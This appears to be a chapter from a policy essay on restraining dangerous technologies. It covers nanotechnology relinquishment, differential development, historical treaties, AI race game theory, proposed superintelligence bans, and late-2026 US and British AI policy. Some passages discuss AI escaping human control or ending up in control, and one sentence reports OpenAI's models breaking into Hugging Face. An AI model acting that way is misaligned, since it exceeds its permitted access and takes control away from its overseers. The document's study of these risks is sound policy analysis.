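Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but wanted much narrower limits. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that nobody could give up a field as broad as nanotechnology, because countless separate projects were making things smaller. He thought a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would agree, for example, never to build a machine that could copy itself in the natural environment. Each machine would also have to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central computer,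 so that an escaped machine could not multiply.

Kurzweil found the record of dealing with computer viruses somewhat reassuring. He estimated that the damage from viruses was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks, and he expected people to respond far more forcefully to anything deadly. But engineers learned to stop viruses by studying attacks that had already happened, and people can replace a ruined computer. Even a forceful response to the first release of something deadly might come too late.

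The philosopher Max More thought relinquishment was unworkable and unethical. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that six billion people would never all give up technologies that offered wealth, cures and weapons. If only responsible countries stopped, they would disarm themselves and leave the knowledge to their enemies. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they give up little by believing and might gain eternal life. Relinquishment looks like a good bet only to someone who thinks we would lose little by it, and More counted among the losses everyone who would die of diseases that genetic engineering and nanotechnology might cure.

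More was right that a broad ban would have sacrificed important benefits. Doctors can now treat sickle cell disease by editing the genes of a patient's own cells, which would not be possible if researchers had abandoned genetic engineering in 2000. But he also argued that even if relinquishment made human survival more likely, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress. That argument would allow people to risk everyone's lives for knowledge, when they may reasonably risk only their own.

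### Building the protection first

In 2002, Bostrom suggested another approach, differential technological development, in which people speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones so that protection comes first. Nobody has to give up a technology forever, because the policy changes only the order in which technologies arrive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a defense against it in 20, and that the world faces a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in each year between them. The total risk is about 10 percent. If governments delayed the technology by three years and brought the defense forward by five, the gap would shrink to two years and the risk to 2 percent.

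In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology, such as a lock that stops unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, makes the dangerous thing itself safer. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, protects people from the danger. A substitute does the same job without the danger, as solar panels do when they replace coal. Governments paid for solar panels while they were still expensive, and the growing market helped cut their price by around 90 percent in the 2010s.

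Rivals can have reasons to share safety technology. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks for nuclear weapons, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that countries should share ways of aligning AI for the same reason, since no country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence.

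Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related policy in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), which he calls defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack, preferably without a central authority deciding who deserves protection. His examples include better air filtering against disease, more secure software, and a system that lets social network users add corrections to misleading posts. Attacks would be less tempting if they were likely to fail, and governments would then have less reason to watch everyone.

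In 2025 Buterin suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if nothing milder seemed sufficient, to give humanity time to prepare. This is a large concession from someone who distrusts central control, and it suggests he is not confident that defences will always be ready in time.

Both policies face the problem von Neumann described, that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. For example, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally created a far deadlier form of mousepox. Nielsen reports that later work made it deadly even to vaccinated mice, which raised fears that someone could do the same to smallpox. AI researchers developed a training method based on human ratings, partly to make models safer. The same method made chatbots useful enough to attract huge investment,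 which paid for more powerful models.

Some inventions strongly favour defence. Masks, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs would help against almost any airborne disease, and they offer an attacker very little. They are good investments even for people who doubt that anyone will engineer a plague. It is harder to name an equally one-sided defence against a superintelligence. Studying a model's internal workings may be the best candidate, because it could expose deception, but what researchers learn could also help them build more capable models.

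### Where restraint has worked

People have tried to hold back several technologies, with very different results.

Joy's favourite precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up on its own in 1969, and most countries later joined the 1972 treaty banning them. Joy explained that such weapons take great effort to create but are easy to copy, so developing them would have helped America's enemies. The United States also had nuclear weapons, so it gave up little. But the example is less encouraging than Joy made it sound, because the treaty has no inspectors and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme.

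The clearest success is the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals. Refrigerators and spray cans used gases that damaged the layer of the atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. After countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they phased out about 99 percent of these chemicals. A few companies made most of them and could sell substitutes, so hardly anyone had to give up refrigeration. Scientists could also detect cheating. When emissions of one banned gas rose in the 2010s, they measured the increase in the air and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

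Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and no binding worldwide treaty forbids human cloning. Dozens of countries have banned it, and the procedure is dangerous, fails often, and offers little to people who can have children in other ways. But this restraint may be fragile. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, despite a broad scientific consensus against such editing.

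Nuclear weapons have spread to only nine countries, though President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Narayanan and Kapoor stress in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this limited success took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was possible at all because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make.

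The same essay describes how the US government tried and failed in the 1990s to control the spread of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The government restricted exports of the software, wanted a way to read private messages itself, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed the code for an encryption method on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. If the controls had worked, they would have held back much of the digital economy.

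| Technology | Gain from breaking the rules | Can outsiders see a breach? | Physical bottleneck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Rarely | Weak | Mostly held, with one huge breach |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Small once substitutes existed | Yes | Few producers | About 99% phased out |
| Human cloning | Small | Rarely | Skilled laboratories | No known case |
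| Nuclear weapons | Large | Often | Uranium or plutonium | Nine countries |
| Encryption | Large | Rarely | None | Controls failed |

Restraint worked best where people gained little by breaking the rules. Where they stood to gain a lot, it worked only if outsiders could detect a breach or control a scarce material, and even then it was expensive and incomplete. Horror at the technology also helped, but it did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme.

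AI offers enormous gains, so the comparison with cloning is not reassuring. A finished model resembles encryption, because anyone who has the file can copy it. Training the most capable models is more like enriching uranium, because it takes huge numbers of advanced chips, many of which come from Taiwan. Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparison with uranium fails because the methods are well known and rivals catch up within months. They are probably right that existing abilities can't be kept secret for long, but access to chips might still limit who can build something much more powerful.

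### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Even developers who fear a catastrophe may race towards it if they think restraint would help a rival. Suppose two developers can each race or slow down, and winning is worth 10 points. If only one races, it wins, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If there is a catastrophe, each developer loses 20 points. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent if both slow down, 20 percent if one races and 30 percent if both race. The table shows the average result for one developer.

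| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 4 | −4 |
| Races | 6 | −1 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get −1, although both would have got 4 by slowing down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for the AI companies' position.

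The outcome depends on how bad the developers think a catastrophe would be. If they count it as a loss of more than 50 points, each does better by slowing down even while the other races. Between about 33 and 50 points, each would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. Inspections could then be enough, because they would provide that trust. Below 33 points, each would want to race even if the other slowed down, so an agreement would also need penalties.

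*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a more detailed model in which the leading developer is willing to pause but the trailing one rushes to catch up. In this model, the problem ends when the trailing developer becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it loses access to chips. If that is right, showing China evidence of AI accidents might do more good than denying it hardware.

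More developers make the problem worse, because the least cautious one can launch a dangerous machine even if the others hold back. If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that such a machine is safe, the chance that at least one will launch it is about 65 percent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks.

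Some people conclude that the most careful country should race ahead and then use its lead to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for the United States in 2024. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on China not attacking while it is losing the race, and on the US government actually using its lead for safety.

They also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and note that talk of a race comes mainly from the United States, often from companies that benefit from it. Their evidence is about China's public behaviour, so a secret programme remains possible. But if the United States races because it wrongly believes China is racing, China may feel forced to join.

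### Stopping superintelligence and keeping other AI

The most direct proposal is to ban superintelligence and allow the rest of AI. An October 2025 statement calling for such a ban has an unusually wide range of backers. The Center for AI Safety reports that they include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and well-known figures from the political left and right.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out a fuller plan in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would stop developers from building machines that combine great intelligence, broad abilities and the freedom to act on their own. Developers could still build systems with only one or two of these properties, such as a tool that designs drugs. Limits on the computing power they may use would enforce the rule.

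Aguirre argues that the alternatives are worse. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the essay, he describes four ways a race could end:

- People stop it, by agreement or by force.
- One side wins and prevents the others from continuing.
- The racers destroy one another's ability to race.
- Several sides reach superintelligence at about the same time.

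He thinks rivals would have reason to attack a side close to winning, because they could expect to lose their power. If several sides built a superintelligence at the same time, each would have rushed, and the machines would probably end up in control. He concludes that stopping the race is the only good outcome. His argument is persuasive if a superintelligence would bring overwhelming power and be very hard to control, but much weaker if countries could copy one another's advances quickly and keep roughly the same balance of power.

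A ban's biggest weakness is that it would have to last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 advanced chips today, and better methods cut that number to a third each year. After five years it would need about 400, which would be far harder for inspectors to find. A limit on chips could therefore delay such a system by several years, but a permanent ban would also have to restrict research into better methods, which starts to resemble the control of knowledge that Joy wanted. The ban would also have to cover software that turns a permitted tool into an agent.

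### Slowing the leading developers

Other proposals would let development continue at a slower pace. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which has 1,224 signatures according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI research carried out by machines, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter explains that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

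In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, so he believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

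His plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same access as an ordinary employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* lists the levels of global agreement he considers possible, from easiest to hardest: a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, shared testing before release, a speed limit on machines that improve themselves, and a general slowdown or pause.

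Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival companies, publicly supported the essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei added that he still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has also begun to slow itself down. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve the next one, and it has delayed part of the next model's training by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes that a future law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

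Any fixed wait between generations would rule out an endless series of ever shorter steps, like the one in the model of an intelligence explosion with r above 1, but the length of the wait matters a great deal. A 14-day wait still allows 26 generations a year. If each generation were twice as able as the last, ability could grow by a factor of 67 million in a year. A 90-day wait allows about four generations, which would limit growth to a factor of about 16. The rule also doesn't limit the size of each step.

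Critics point out that a pause is hard to verify. The New Indian Express compares it to the treaty of 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect. Amodei compares his speed limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could solve this problem for Anthropic and OpenAI, but they would do little about a secret Chinese programme unless China let them in.

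Some critics also suspect a commercial motive. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports their complaint that the rules would protect Anthropic's lead and hold back smaller companies. Amodei may be sincere and still benefit, so the details of the rules matter more than his motives. A rule covering only the most powerful models would burden small companies much less than a licence required of every developer.

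### Resilience instead of restriction

In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should focus on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose relying on non-proliferation, which tries to keep most people from gaining dangerous abilities. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting the leading companies can delay the spread of an ability by only that long.

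A longer delay would require much harsher rules. Governments might have to ban downloadable models, approve each new release and restrict where researchers can work. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could still make these rules ineffective, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared. People would then demand similar controls on the next powerful digital technology.

The essay's main example of resilience is computer security. The early internet suffered severe attacks, and teenagers brought down some of its largest websites. People responded by fixing browsers and operating systems and by paying anyone who reported a flaw. Programs that find flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and they have become important tools for defenders, who have better access than attackers to the systems they test. Against biological attacks, the essay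 recommends checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have been slow to do such work, because it takes money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. They also accept that limiting access to a new model can help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. The two approaches can therefore work together, and a few months of delay are valuable if hospitals and power companies use them to repair their systems.

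Their case is strong where misuse is survivable but weaker for an existential catastrophe, because society would have to withstand the first attempt. It also addresses people who misuse widely available models, whereas a machine that escaped human control would probably be one of the most advanced and would escape before anyone else had a copy. A lag of a few months could also matter more if progress accelerated. If ability doubles every 17 months, a model six months behind is about 78 percent as able as the leader. If it doubles every three months, that model is only a quarter as able, and defenders who use it might be badly outmatched.

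### The US and British governments in late 2026

The US government preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord asks each company for internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is not a law and sets no limit on how capable models may become. It says laws might eventually require the same steps, but Trump also described AI as a contest with China and said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

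The government had nevertheless shown that it could stop a company. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Britain put more emphasis on an international agreement. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He planned to pursue this through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Neither country had passed a law against building a superintelligence.
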